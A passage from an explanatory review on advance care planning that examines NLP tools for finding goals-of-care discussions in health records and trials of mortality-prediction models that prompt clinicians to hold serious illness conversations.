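The trials in Melbourne, in European cancer hospitals and in parkinsonism all enrolled people who were already old or seriously ill, and followed them for a year at most. They didn't test documents that people sign in good health and need ten years later. The case against such documents rests more on evidence that people change their minds, misjudge life with a disability, and can't foresee which decision will come up. That is a good reason to distrust a list of refused treatments written at 68, but a much weaker reason to avoid naming a surrogate at that age, because a surrogate can respond to circumstances the patient never imagined.

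If an oncologist asks about goals close to the decision, nobody has to find an old form or work out whether it still applies. But there is little direct evidence that this produces goal-concordant care either. In the Pennsylvania study, 44% of patients who saw a palliative care team had matching care in at least three-quarters of their periods, compared with 14% of the others. However, those teams also tend to document goals more often, which gives reviewers more periods that they can count as a match. Critics of advance care planning are therefore recommending an alternative that hasn't yet met the standard they apply to planning. Asking close to the decision is still probably the better choice for a patient who can speak, because less can go wrong between her answer and her treatment.

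Many patients can't speak for themselves by then. Detering and colleagues screened 871 hospital patients aged 80 or over and excluded 368 (42%) because they weren't competent to take part. For such patients, the last good opportunity to ask came earlier, perhaps at a clinic visit after the illness had become serious but before they lost the ability to decide. An answer from that visit could still be wrong, but it will be much more recent than a form signed in good health.

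An AI system designed to get more people to complete directives could meet its target without changing anyone's care, as hospitals can when Medicare counts discussions. It would do more good by supporting the later steps, such as keeping the surrogate's name where an emergency team will see it and showing an old statement with its date and the patient's reason. Before a major decision, it could prompt the clinician to ask whether the statement still holds, or point out that nobody has recorded a goal.

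## Can software find the goals already written in a patient's record?

A patient may tell one doctor exactly what she wants without the next doctor finding out. Clinicians mostly record goals in free text, meaning ordinary sentences, which could be in an admission summary, a clinic letter or a social worker's note from two years ago. Hospitals also have forms for recording goals, and *Forms or Free-Text?* (2023) compared the two in the records of 435 cancer patients from three health systems. Notes contained some advance care planning for 54.7% of the patients, and scanned forms and directives did for 42.9%. Of the patients with any scanned document, 16.6% had only blank, incomplete, misfiled or otherwise unusable ones.

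A doctor looking for a patient's goals therefore has to read the notes, and there are far too many of them. Curtis, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention to promote communication about goals of care*, describe a trial of 2,512 patients in three University of Washington hospitals. Over 30 days, these patients accumulated about 320 million words of notes, which would have taken reviewers an estimated 3,000 hours to read. *Assessment of a zero-shot large language model in measuring documented goals-of-care discussions*, first posted as a preprint in 2025, used records from trials in similar patients, and less than 1% of the text in those records was about goals.

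Natural-language processing (NLP), software that finds or classifies information in text, can do much of this reading. Researchers have mostly used it to count goals-of-care discussions for studies. A doctor at the bedside needs to know what the patient said and whether it still holds, which is harder to determine.

### From notes to a score for each patient

Researchers first have to decide what counts as a goals-of-care discussion. *Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention on Documented Goals-of-Care Discussions in Hospitalized Patients*, a pilot trial, used Secunda's definition, the overarching aims of a patient's care. It also counted discussions about hospice or comfort care, but not a discussion of code status alone or a mention of an old advance directive. *Video Intervention and Goals-of-Care Documentation in Hospitalized Older Adults* counted any documented conversation about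 limiting life-sustaining treatment. A note that said only "discussed code status, patient wants DNR" would probably have counted in the video trial but not in the pilot, so software that flagged it could be right in one study and wrong in the other.

People then label notes by hand. In *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2023), five reviewers read 4,642 notes from 150 patients in the pilot and marked the goals-of-care discussions, which took 287 hours over four months. They found discussions in 340 notes (7%), from only 34 of the patients.

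Lee and colleagues used the labelled notes to train a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns each word into a list of 768 numbers that depends on the words around it, so "goal" gets different numbers in "goal blood pressure 120" and "her goal is to get home". This version had already been trained on biomedical papers and hospital records. They added a final layer that estimates how likely a piece of text is to contain a goals-of-care discussion, then adjusted the whole model until its estimates fitted the reviewers' labels as closely as possible.

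BERT can process at most 512 words or parts of words at once, so the software cuts each note into passages and scores them separately. The trial's 44,324 notes became 2.64 million passages. A note's score is the highest score of any passage in it, and a patient's score is the highest of any passage in her record.

Using the highest score makes sense because one recorded conversation is enough to show that a patient had a discussion, but it also means that one wrongly flagged passage is enough to flag a patient with no discussion on record. The average patient had about 1,050 passages. If the software wrongly flagged one passage in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 65% of the patients who had no discussion on record. Something similar happened at the sensitive setting the researchers eventually chose, where the software flagged 0.8% of passages, but those passages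 came from 78% of the patients.

### What an F1 of 0.83 means

Accuracy has two sides here. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of notes with goals that the software finds. Precision is the share of flagged notes that really contain goals. Researchers often combine them in a single figure, F1, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a patient's record has 1,000 notes, 100 of which contain goals, and the software has a precision and a recall of 0.83, so its F1 is also 0.83. It finds 83 of the 100 notes, misses 17, and flags 17 others that contain no goals. For the same performance, its specificity, the share of notes without goals that it correctly leaves unflagged, sounds much better, at 883 out of 900, or 98%.

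High specificity is especially misleading when few notes contain goals. Lee, Brumback and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Goals of Care Conversations in the Electronic Health Record*, tested an early program on 3,183 notes from patients with serious illnesses. It had a sensitivity of 82.3% and a specificity of 97.4%. The researchers had picked the notes deliberately, and 22% of them contained goals, so about 90% of the program's flags were right. Uyeda, Curtis and colleagues (2022), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of three natural language processing modeling approaches*, took 4,391 notes from 150 hospital patients and found goals in only 2.3%. If the early program had the same sensitivity and specificity on those notes, only about 43% of its flags would be right.

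Many studies also report the AUC, which is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen note with goals higher than a randomly chosen note without them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like specificity, the AUC can be high even when most of the notes the software flags contain no goals. The simplest program that Uyeda and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.907, but at the setting where it found 70% of the 99 notes with goals, it also flagged about 360 notes without them.

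### Keywords, trained classifiers and prompted models

Curtis and colleagues report that searching for the phrase "goals of care" finds only 38.3% of the notes with a goals-of-care discussion. A doctor can record a goal without using any of those words, for example by writing "she wants to be at her grandson's graduation and not in here".

A longer list of keywords works better, particularly when people check the results. *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information* (Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of oncology notes with F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.97 for different kinds of planning. Reviewers checked the text that the keywords had picked out, so the scores measure the software and the reviewers together. This method took one to five minutes per patient, compared with 30 to 120 for reading the record by hand.

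Uyeda and colleagues compared three programs that worked without a reviewer. The first counted how often each word appeared, ignoring word order (a "bag of words"). The second looked for features the researchers had specified in rules, and the third did both. The table compares them with the BERT model that Lee and colleagues tested on 2,480 notes a year later, each at a setting that finds about 70% of the notes with goals.

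| Software | Share of notes with goals | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| Rules | 2.3% | 50.4% |
| Bag of words and rules | 2.3% | 49.3% |
| Trained BERT | 12.2% | 83.6% |

BERT's large apparent lead is at least partly because goals were about five times as common in its notes, which makes high precision easier to achieve. With the same sensitivity and specificity on notes where only 2.3% contained goals, its precision would have been about 46%, slightly below that of the rules. Its AUC for notes, 0.962, was also close to the combined program's 0.965. This doesn't show that BERT is no better than rules, because the studies used different notes and probably somewhat different definitions, but it does mean we can't tell from the table how much better BERT is.

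A large language model (LLM), which can process and generate text, removes the need for thousands of labelled notes. Researchers describe in plain words what they are looking for and ask the model whether a piece of text contains it. This is called zero-shot prompting when the model is given no worked examples. The 2025 preprint compared Llama 3.3, a publicly available LLM used in this way, with a BERT model trained on the 4,642 labelled notes. On the records of 617 patients that neither model had processed before, Llama had an AUC of 0.979 and BERT 0.981, and both had an F1 of 0.83.

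This is a good result for Llama, because BERT had the advantage of training on notes from the same series of trials as the test records. BERT could lose that advantage at another hospital, where doctors write differently. Lee and colleagues can't simply share their model with other hospitals, because they trained it on identifiable patient records and it might reveal some of them. A hospital could run Llama itself, but it would still need people to label some of its own notes to check the answers. Labelling the test notes alone took 204 hours for the 2023 study. Llama 3.3 is no longer a recent model, so newer prompted LLMs may score higher.

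Some of the remaining errors may reflect disagreement among the people who labelled the notes rather than mistakes by the software. Albashayreh, Herr, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Natural Language Processing and High-Dimensional Clinical Notes*, had trained people label 913 notes from a hospital in the American Midwest. The labellers agreed 90.5% of the time, so software that matched one of them perfectly would still disagree with another on about one note in ten. Their BERT model reached an F1 of 0.936, well above the 0.83 in the other comparison. The difference could reflect a better model, clearer notes or a larger share of notes with goals.

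Few of these tools have reached ordinary care. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 studies, 16 of them mainly about communication and NLP. Of all 121 studies, 66% had tested their software only on data from the setting where it was built, and 87% hadn't checked whether it worked equally well for different groups of patients. Unequal performance could matter a lot when software is used to find patients' goals. For example, if conversations held through an interpreter are recorded in shorter notes, software might miss more of those patients' goals.

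### The Jumpstart trial

The trial that produced those 320 million words is the largest test described here of NLP as a measuring tool. Curtis and colleagues tested whether a nudge, a prompt that makes an action more likely without requiring it, would lead hospital doctors to discuss goals more often. Eligible patients were 80 or over, or 55 or over with a chronic life-limiting illness. They had been in hospital for 12 to 96 hours, and nobody had documented a goals-of-care discussion during that stay.

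The hospital teams for a randomly chosen half of the patients received an email with a "Jumpstart Guide" and a pager reminder. The guide suggested that a goals-of-care discussion might be appropriate and offered wording adapted from VitalTalk's training. The patients received nothing. The main outcome was whether a clinician documented a discussion within the next 30 days.

The email had a small effect. GeriPal's *Jumpstarting goals of care convos* reports an increase of 4 percentage points, or about one extra documented discussion for every 25 patients. The increase was around 10 points among patients from racial or ethnic minorities. Earlier versions of Jumpstart had much larger effects, raising the share of patients with a discussion from 31% to 74% in outpatient clinics and from 8% to 21% in the hospital pilot. Those versions built the guide from surveys of patients or their families,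 while the later one used only data from the record and went only to clinicians. The change made it possible to cover thousands of patients, but it may have removed the part that worked best. Doug White and Sarah Anderson argue in an editorial mentioned by GeriPal that even 4 points matters across a whole population, which is reasonable given how little an email costs.

The software picked out 22,187 passages, typically about 50 words long, and three research coordinators checked its findings by reading passages in random order without knowing which group the patient was in. They could stop at the first confirmed discussion for each patient, so they read only 7,494 passages, which took 34.3 hours. Building the system had taken more than 500 hours of programming and 491 hours of labelling. The total for this trial was about a third of the 3,000 hours that full manual review would have needed,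 and the software saves more time if later trials reuse it.

This method still misses a patient if every discussion in the record scores too low to be reviewed. Lee and colleagues estimated that it found 92.6% of the patients with a documented discussion. Aiming to find all of them would have required reading about 1.2 million passages. *A modular pipeline for natural language processing-screened human abstraction* describes a second trial, with 617 patients, in which reviewers achieved a sensitivity of nearly 100% by reading only 3,509 passages in 27.9 hours.

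### How errors weaken a trial

Misclassified patients make a real difference between two groups look smaller. If software alone decides which patients had a discussion, the share it reports is:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

At its best setting for classifying patients, BERT had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 89.2%. If 33.5% of patients in the control group and 43.5% in the other group really had a documented discussion, the software would report 34.8% and 42.0%, so a true gain of 10 points would appear as 7.2 points. The control group's figure would be almost right because the missed patients and false alarms nearly cancel out, so a researcher who checked only that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem.

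A smaller apparent difference is harder to tell from chance. Lee and colleagues calculated how large the true difference would have to be for a trial of 2,512 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% statistical power).

| Way of measuring the outcome | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
| People read every note | 5.4 points |
| People read the passages that the software flags | 5.7 points |
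| Software alone | 7.6 points |

The trial therefore lost very little statistical power by having people check the flagged passages. With software alone, it would have needed about twice as many patients to match the power of full manual review.

Jumpstart's actual effect was smaller than any of the figures in the table, so detecting it took some luck. In a trial of this size, a difference must be nearly 4 points to be statistically significant. By a rough calculation, using software alone would have shrunk the measured effect to about 3 points, and the researchers would probably have reported that the email made no significant difference.

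The calculation assumes that the software makes the same errors in both groups, which may not be true when a nudge suggests wording. A doctor who has just read the guide might write a more explicit note, which the software would find more easily. If the true share was 33.5% in both groups, but the software found 95% of the discussions in the Jumpstart group and 90% in the control group, that alone would produce a 1.7-point difference. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be a large part of a 4-point effect. Researchers could check by reading a random sample of complete records from each group.

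### From finding a discussion to reading the goal

A flag shows a doctor that somebody discussed goals with the patient, but the doctor also needs to know what the patient said, and the note may not include it. *How well do documented goals-of-care discussions for patients with stage IV cancer* examined the records of hospital patients whose cancer had spread. Of the documented discussions, 83% included the patient's goals and values. Only 22% included a prognosis, so a later doctor often couldn't tell whether patients had heard one before describing their goals.

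Auriemma and colleagues point out that even when a note records a patient's goal, distinguishing it from other goals is harder than detecting that a discussion took place. Earlier studies relied on limited substitutes such as code status. Greene, Broadwater and colleagues (2025) used NLP to check notes about cancer patients for eight components, including fears, goals and how much the patient wanted to know. This gives a hospital a better idea of what its clinicians leave out, but software may still fail to correctly report a goal that is in the note.

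Ekbote and colleagues tried to extract the content of notes about goals of care. They used 100 notes that clinicians had written specifically on this subject, so the model didn't have to find them first. Nurses recorded four things from each note: the patient's priorities, their code status, the person who would decide for them, and any forms they had completed. The researchers then asked an LLM called Mistral to do the same without worked examples, answering "Not stated" if the note didn't contain the information.

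To compare the answers, they used a model related to BERT to turn each one into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the closest match. The averages were 0.814 for code status, 0.781 for forms, 0.770 for priorities and 0.609 for the decision-maker. These scores measure similarity, not the percentage of answers that were correct. "Wants resuscitation" and "does not want resuscitation" share most of their words and concern the same subject, so this kind of measure could rate them as quite similar, even though confusing them could be the software's worst error.

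The human check is easier to interpret. A hospital doctor rated the summaries of 20 of the notes from 1 to 5, without knowing who had produced each one. The nurses' summaries averaged 4 and the model's averaged 3. A summary as good as the model's might help a doctor decide which note to open, but she shouldn't write an order from it. Ekbote and colleagues propose linking each item to the note it came from, which would let her read the original sentence in a few seconds. The link is particularly important for identifying the patient's decision-maker, the item on which the model did worst, because a mistake could lead the hospital to phone the wrong relative.

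Even a correct summary gives the clinician's version of what the patient said. The woman in the oncology clinic said she didn't want to "sit there in June like that", but her oncologist might have written "declines chemotherapy, prioritises quality of life", and software can't recover the graduation from that note. In the study of stage IV cancer, clinicians seldom wrote about patients' emotional or spiritual concerns, so a fear like hers of losing the clinic's attention would probably be missing too. If patients could read and correct the summary, they would catch some of these omissions.

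### Copied notes and silent records

Doctors often start a new note by copying the last one and updating what has changed. A sentence about goals that they leave unchanged gets a new date each time. Suppose the oncologist's note from April says that the woman is putting off the new drug, and a colleague copies it in May, June and July. Software would find the same goal in four notes. A doctor could reasonably take that for a firm and recent preference, even though nobody has asked her since April and the graduation has passed.

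The trial software's scoring method would add to this problem. Taking the highest score in a record is a sensible way to find out whether a discussion ever happened, but it ignores dates, so the software would select the clearest statement even if a later one contradicted it. Ekbote and colleagues write that identifying current information is critical for use in high-stakes care, but they leave it for future research. Their pilot couldn't test it because they used only one note per patient.

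Copied text can also affect research. In the Jumpstart trial, reviewers saw short passages in random order, so they may have had trouble telling a new conversation from a sentence copied from an old clinic letter. Leaving out patients who had a discussion earlier in the same stay removed one source of copied text but not others.

Software can easily solve part of this problem by comparing each passage with the patient's earlier notes, finding where the wording first appears, and showing that date instead of the latest one. It could then list the different statements in date order, with a link to each, so that readers can see any change of mind. But it can't tell whether a doctor who left the old sentence in had checked it with the patient, which only the doctor or the patient would know.

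Records with no goals in them are at least as common. In the sample that Lee and colleagues used to test BERT, about 64% of patients had no documented goals-of-care discussion within 30 days, although all of them were old or seriously ill. Albashayreh and colleagues ran their model on 247,241 notes about 4,341 patients who had since died. It detected a goals-of-care conversation for 85% of them, but the first one came a median of 28 days before death. The first conversation about who should decide for the patient came a median of 8 days before death. A doctor who searched the same records two months before each patient died would have found no goals-of-care conversation for most of them.

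An empty result can mean that nobody asked the patient, that somebody asked but didn't write down the answer, that the conversation is in another hospital's records, or that the software missed the note. Such misses aren't rare. At a setting where BERT found 79% of the patients with a documented discussion, 11% of the patients it didn't flag also had one.

A doctor can't tell from any of these explanations what the patient wants. If software fills the space with "Full Code" or "no limits on treatment", the hospital's default looks like the patient's choice, and a doctor who is short of time may see no reason to ask. For the woman in the oncology clinic, whose record contained nothing about her wishes before April, the correct output would have been "no goals found", with the dates and types of notes that the software had searched.

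## Can a predicted risk of death tell clinicians when to ask?

When software finds no goals in a patient's record, somebody still has to ask the patient. A large cancer centre may have thousands of such patients, and its doctors can't hold a 30-minute conversation with all of them in the same month. Some hospitals therefore use software to predict which patients are most likely to die soon, and start with them. At best, doctors can use the prediction to estimate how long they may have left to ask a patient about her goals, but they can't use it to work out what those goals are.

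### From a blood test to a text message

A well-studied system of this kind ran in nine cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested it on 14,607 patients in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. The system starts with a model that estimates each patient's chance of dying within 180 days. According to *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention*, a later analysis of the trial, the model uses demographic details, other illnesses, laboratory results and some measurements from heart tracings. It is gradient-boosted, which means it adds up the results of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. If the 78-year-old woman in the oncology clinic had been a patient there, the model could have used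 her blood results but would not have taken her grandson's graduation into account.

Every Thursday morning, the software calculated this risk for everyone with an appointment the following week. It then listed each clinician's highest-risk patients, up to six, leaving out anyone below 10%. Clinicians received an email with a link to their list, which described the patients as people "who may benefit from an SIC" (serious illness conversation). By default, they also got a text message on the morning of the appointment reminding them to consider having the conversation. The text was not sent if they had ticked a box to stop it or the record showed a conversation in the previous two months. Patients could still answer however they liked.

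The weekly email also showed clinicians how many conversations they had recorded in the past four weeks and how their count compared with their colleagues' counts. All the clinicians had trained with Ariadne Labs' guide at least three months earlier, so they already knew which questions to ask.

The 10% floor involves a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Suppose that missing a patient who dies within 180 days does an amount of harm M, and that prompting a conversation with a patient who lives longer has a cost C. If p is the predicted risk, a prompt is worth sending when

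p × M > (1 − p) × C

The two sides are equal when p = C / (M + C), so a floor of 10% makes sense if missing a patient (M) is nine times as bad as prompting an unnecessary conversation (C). Someone who thinks the conversation also helps patients who live for years would put C close to zero and lower the floor as far as doctors' time allowed. For a doctor with many very ill patients, the limit of six names probably mattered more than the floor, because even a patient with a 25% risk might not have made the list.

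### What a flag at 36% means

After the prompts began, the median predicted risk of death within 180 days at flagged appointments was 36%. If the model is calibrated, about 64 of every 100 patients with that prediction would still be alive after 180 days. A quarter of flagged appointments were for patients with a predicted risk of 20% or less, and at least 80 of every 100 of these patients would still be alive. A doctor who assumes a flagged patient is dying will therefore be wrong more often than right.

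A model's score may also be a poor guide to the real risk. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a model that scored hospital patients on their risk of dying within 30 days or leaving for hospice care. The 336 patients in the main comparison had an average score of 0.44. If that were a probability, about 148 of them would be expected to die or go to a hospice, but 29 died within 30 days of admission and seven left hospital with orders for comfort or hospice care.

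The researchers excluded patients whose records already showed limits on treatment or a goals-of-care discussion. Those patients were probably among the sickest, so the score may have been more accurate for the hospitals' patients as a whole. But a hospital looking for patients nobody has asked about their goals would exclude the same group, so it needs to check the model's predictions against what happens to the patients who remain.

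Predictions can also go out of date. Krishnamurthy and colleagues interviewed cancer clinicians, some of whom doubted that a model could stay reliable while treatments were changing so quickly. If a new drug helps people live longer, a model trained on earlier patients will overestimate the risk of dying for those who take it.

The Pennsylvania model picked out patients who were much sicker than average. In a longer follow-up, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 35.2% of high-risk patients had died by the end of the study, compared with 3.4% of the others. These figures can't show whether the 180-day predictions were accurate, because the researchers didn't follow every patient for 180 days. But a hospital can't rely on the flag alone, since 622 of the 1,417 patients who died (44%) weren't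 in the high-risk group.

Even a perfect estimate of survival would leave out much of what a patient needs to know. Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, interviewed 18 Canadian doctors in training, who generally welcomed the idea of an AI tool that estimates survival. The researchers concluded that the tool would be more useful if it also predicted patients' function, quality of life and response to treatment. Knowing how likely she is to be able to follow a graduation ceremony in June would tell the woman in the clinic more than her chance of being alive in October.

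### What changed in Pennsylvania

Manz and colleagues randomised the order in which the clinics started receiving prompts. No clinic received them for the first four weeks, and then two groups of clinics joined every four weeks until all eight groups were taking part. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic gets to use the system, but most of the prompted appointments come later than the unprompted ones, so the researchers have to adjust for anything else that changed over those months.

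Clinicians recorded a serious illness conversation for 304 of 1,999 high-risk appointments (15.2%) with the prompts and 77 of 2,125 (3.6%) without them. The adjusted difference was 11.6 percentage points, or about one extra conversation for every nine high-risk appointments. The results table gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.2 to 15.5. The article's text gives the upper limit as 12.5, which looks like a misprint because it is implausibly close to the estimate.

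Clinicians in the control period had already been getting weekly emails about their own and their colleagues' conversations for about a year, so the trial mostly tested the effect of adding the list of patients and the texts. Notes of any kind in the advance care planning section of the record also rose by 11.7 points, so clinicians weren't simply switching to the serious illness template for notes they would have put in that section anyway. They may still have recorded some conversations there that they would otherwise have put in ordinary clinic notes.

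The prompts also seem to have led clinicians to have more conversations with patients who weren't on their lists. The share of those patients' appointments with a recorded conversation rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. Because there were far more of these appointments than appointments with listed patients, they accounted for slightly more than half of the conversations recorded after the prompts began (328 of 632). Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians had got used to thinking about prognosis. The emails may also have helped, because they included counts of conversations with all patients.

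The increase lasted. Over 40 weeks, clinicians recorded conversations at 13.5% of high-risk appointments with the prompts and 3.4% without. Among patients who died, 31.4% had a recorded conversation in the intervention period, compared with 19.5% in the control period, so more than two-thirds had none even with the prompts.

Among patients who died, the share given chemotherapy or a checkpoint inhibitor (a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer) in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% (24 of 231) in the control period to 7.5% (72 of 957) in the intervention period. Hospice use, deaths in hospital and intensive care in the last month of life didn't change.

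It is hard to tell how much of the fall in drug treatment the prompts caused. After adjusting for clinic and time period, Manz and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.25, which would be a very large effect, but the raw figures give about 0.70. The adjusted ratio was 0.37 for high-risk patients and 0.84 for the others, and neither was statistically significant. The overall result is therefore more extreme than that for either group. Only 96 patients had late treatment, and with so few the estimate may depend heavily on the statistical model.

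### Stronger and weaker trials

A trial that randomises doctors and compares both groups over the same months has less need to adjust for time. *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial at Duke University's hospital, with 70 physicians and 314 patients. When a model identified a patient as at high risk of death, half of the physicians got an email and a page recommending a conversation. These physicians documented a conversation for 34.7% of their patients, compared with 19.6% in the control group.

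But when the researchers counted conversations documented by any clinician, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the notified physicians may have held conversations that a colleague would otherwise have had. That could still be useful, since the doctor in charge can act on the answer at once. But for the patient, whether anyone asked matters more than who did, and the trial was too small to show whether the prompts made it more likely that someone would ask.

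*Automated patient selection and care coaches to increase advance care planning* (Gensheimer, Teuteberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Stanford. It had a stepped-wedge design like Pennsylvania's, but it divided the work differently, between oncologists and trained care coaches. Software selected patients with metastatic cancer whose predicted survival was under two years. Oncologists received weekly email requests to document a prognosis, and the coaches contacted the patients for the rest of the conversation. Oncologists documented a prognosis within 14 days of 2.9% of visits, compared with 1.1% without the programme. This was a large relative increase, but the rate remained low. The measure covers only the oncologists' part, so it can't show how many patients told a coach what mattered to them.

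The study by Chi and colleagues had the weakest design and the most impressive result. One hospital in the St Louis area used the prompts, and the researchers matched its patients with similar ones at three neighbouring hospitals. Doctors documented a goals-of-care discussion for 60% of patients at the first hospital and 16% at the others. In the months before the prompts, the figures had been 16% and 11%. The researchers compared the two gaps by dividing one odds ratio by the other:

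(100/68 ÷ 27/141) / (15/79 ÷ 12/95) = 7.68 / 1.50 ≈ 5.11

The article describes this as patients being five times more likely to have a discussion, but the figure is a ratio of odds. The gap between the hospitals grew by about 39 percentage points.

| Trial | How the researchers formed the groups | What they counted | With prompts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Randomised physicians, compared over the same period | Patients with a conversation noted by the notified physician | 34.7% | 19.6% |
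| Manz and colleagues | Randomised clinics to different start dates | High-risk appointments with a conversation noted | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| Gensheimer and colleagues | Randomised oncologists to different start dates | Visits with a prognosis noted | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Chi and colleagues | Matched patients from different hospitals | Patients with a discussion noted | 60% | 16% |

The percentages don't show which system works best, because each study counted something different. Chi and colleagues counted any documented discussion of code status, whereas the Pennsylvania trial counted only discussions documented in a particular template. In the St Louis study, a member of the research team also read each patient's record and messaged the doctor. Doctors may find such a message harder to ignore than an automatic text, so the large effect, even if real, could disappear if a hospital automated the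 messages.

The Mayo Clinic's 2023 randomised trial was about referrals to palliative care. Palliative care specialists are often good at asking patients about their goals, but a referral doesn't show that anyone has asked.

### Is it the prediction or the reminder?

The prompts might work because the prediction corrects a doctor's overoptimism, or because a text on the right morning reminds her to do something she already meant to do. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested the first explanation. In the study, 51 oncologists read descriptions of three imaginary patients with advanced lung cancer, estimated how long each would live, and decided whether to recommend advance care planning and palliative care. They answered the same questions again with an estimate from a hypothetical algorithm.

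At first, 54.9% of the doctors' survival estimates were within a third of the benchmark, which the researchers had based on a published prognostic index. With the algorithm's estimate, the share rose to 75.8%, though the gain depended on the format. Accuracy was 82.3% when the algorithm gave a range of months, 88.2% when it also compared the patient with the doctor's other patients, and 56.8% when it gave only the comparison, such as "a poor prognosis". Part of this improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers had centred the range of months on the benchmark.

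The doctors' recommendations barely changed after they saw the algorithm's estimate. They had already recommended advance care planning in 81.7% of cases, and only about two of the 153 recommendations changed, compared with about one for palliative care. Parikh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have stuck to their first decision, felt short of time or staff, or not seen a large enough change in prognosis to alter their plan. The rate could also hardly rise for the sickest patient, for whom 98% of doctors had already recommended planning.

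Recommending a conversation for an imaginary patient takes no time, so the survey can't show what these oncologists do in a busy clinic. But they knew that such conversations were a good idea. Yet in the Pennsylvania clinics before the prompts, trained clinicians recorded one at fewer than 4% of high-risk appointments. This suggests that the reminder had more effect than the information, although the model still determined which patients it covered. None of these trials can show how much the model contributes, because none compared its list with a simpler one, such as every patient with metastatic cancer.

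Further nudges seem to add little. The Pennsylvania hospitals kept the lists and texts after the first trial, and Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, tested two additions with 4,450 high-risk patients. Some clinicians also got weekly comparisons with their colleagues, and some patients got a three-question survey before their appointment to start them thinking. Across all groups, nearly 88% of patients had no documented conversation over six months. Clinicians documented one for 11.2% of patients with the lists and texts alone, 11.5% with either addition, and 14.1% with both. The evidence that the two additions worked better together was borderline (P = .049).

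Extra alerts also take up clinicians' attention. *Provider Interaction With an Electronic Health Record Notification to Identify Eligible Patients* describes software that alerted primary care clinicians to patients who might suit a trial of advance care planning. Forty-five clinicians received 17,047 alerts about 2,877 patients, an average of almost 380 per clinician and about six per patient. They referred 10.1% of the patients. Some of the others may have been unsuitable or unwilling, but clinicians probably also give less thought to an alert they have already dismissed several times. The Pennsylvania limit of six names a week seems sensible in comparison.

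### Prompting when the treatment changes

A hospital can also choose patients by what is happening in their treatment. PATH-SIC, a trial published in June 2026, used data from cancer treatment pathways, decision trees that guide oncologists' choice of drugs. Patients could enter when they reached a "poor prognosis node", a point in the tree associated with a short life expectancy, according to the trial's registration, Veeva's *Pathways to Advance Targeted and Helpful Serious Illness Conversations*. The ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care* reports results for 1,051 patients who were starting a treatment linked to a poor prognosis and had no serious illness conversation recorded in the previous six months.

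The researchers randomised patients to four groups. In one, the clinician got an email before an appointment. In another, the patient got a letter and questionnaire encouraging a conversation. The third group got both, and the fourth got neither. The table shows how many patients had a conversation within 60 days. The first count comes from the advance care planning section of the record, and the second from NLP software that searched clinicians' notes.

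| Nudge | Planning section | Text of notes, found by NLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 22.6% |
| Patient only | 10.6% | 22.3% |
| Clinician only | 16.7% | 28.8% |
| Both | 17.3% | 32.5% |

The clinician's email accounts for nearly all of the increase, as Elise Carey, a palliative care specialist who wasn't involved in the trial, also told The ASCO Post. Of the patients whose clinicians got an email, about 17.0% had a conversation recorded in the planning section, compared with 10.7% of the rest. For the letter, the figures were 14.0% and 13.6%. The two email groups had almost the same rates, 17.3% and 16.7%, although only the group with both nudges did significantly better than the group with none. The letter may still have helped some patients prepare, which a count of conversations wouldn't show.

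The table's last column suggests that trials can miss many conversations if they count only those recorded in a special template or section. The Pennsylvania rates may be too low for the same reason, though NLP also makes mistakes.

PATH-SIC didn't compare its trigger with a mortality model, and its percentages aren't comparable with Pennsylvania's because the patients and follow-up periods differed. The main argument for its approach is timing. Whether to start another drug with a poor outlook usually depends on the patient's preferences, so their answer can change what happens next. The oncologist can also see why the prompt has arrived, which is harder with a score built from dozens of measurements.

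For the woman in the clinic, second-line chemotherapy could have triggered a prompt even if her blood results looked good and a mortality model had predicted an 8% risk of death. But PATH-SIC enrolled patients already starting the new treatment. If the reminder comes after she has agreed to the drug, her oncologist has missed the best time to ask. A better system would prompt him when he opens the list of possible drugs.

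### Does a high risk of death mean that a patient needs to talk?

Critics of mortality triggers can point out that a person's risk of dying is a poor measure of her need for a conversation. A woman choosing between lumpectomy and mastectomy may be very unlikely to die within six months, but her surgeon still has to ask what matters to her. Someone in the early stages of dementia may live for years but lose the ability to answer long before dying. Conversely, a patient with a 60% risk of dying may already have had that conversation in full at another hospital.

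Defenders can reply that a mortality score is only meant to help doctors decide whom to ask first. Missing a patient with two months to live leaves less time to correct the mistake than missing one with two years, and a patient who survives hasn't lost anything by talking about her goals. These are good reasons to use the score to add patients to a doctor's list, but not to leave others off. A hospital that relies only on the score could start treating the lack of a flag as permission not to ask.

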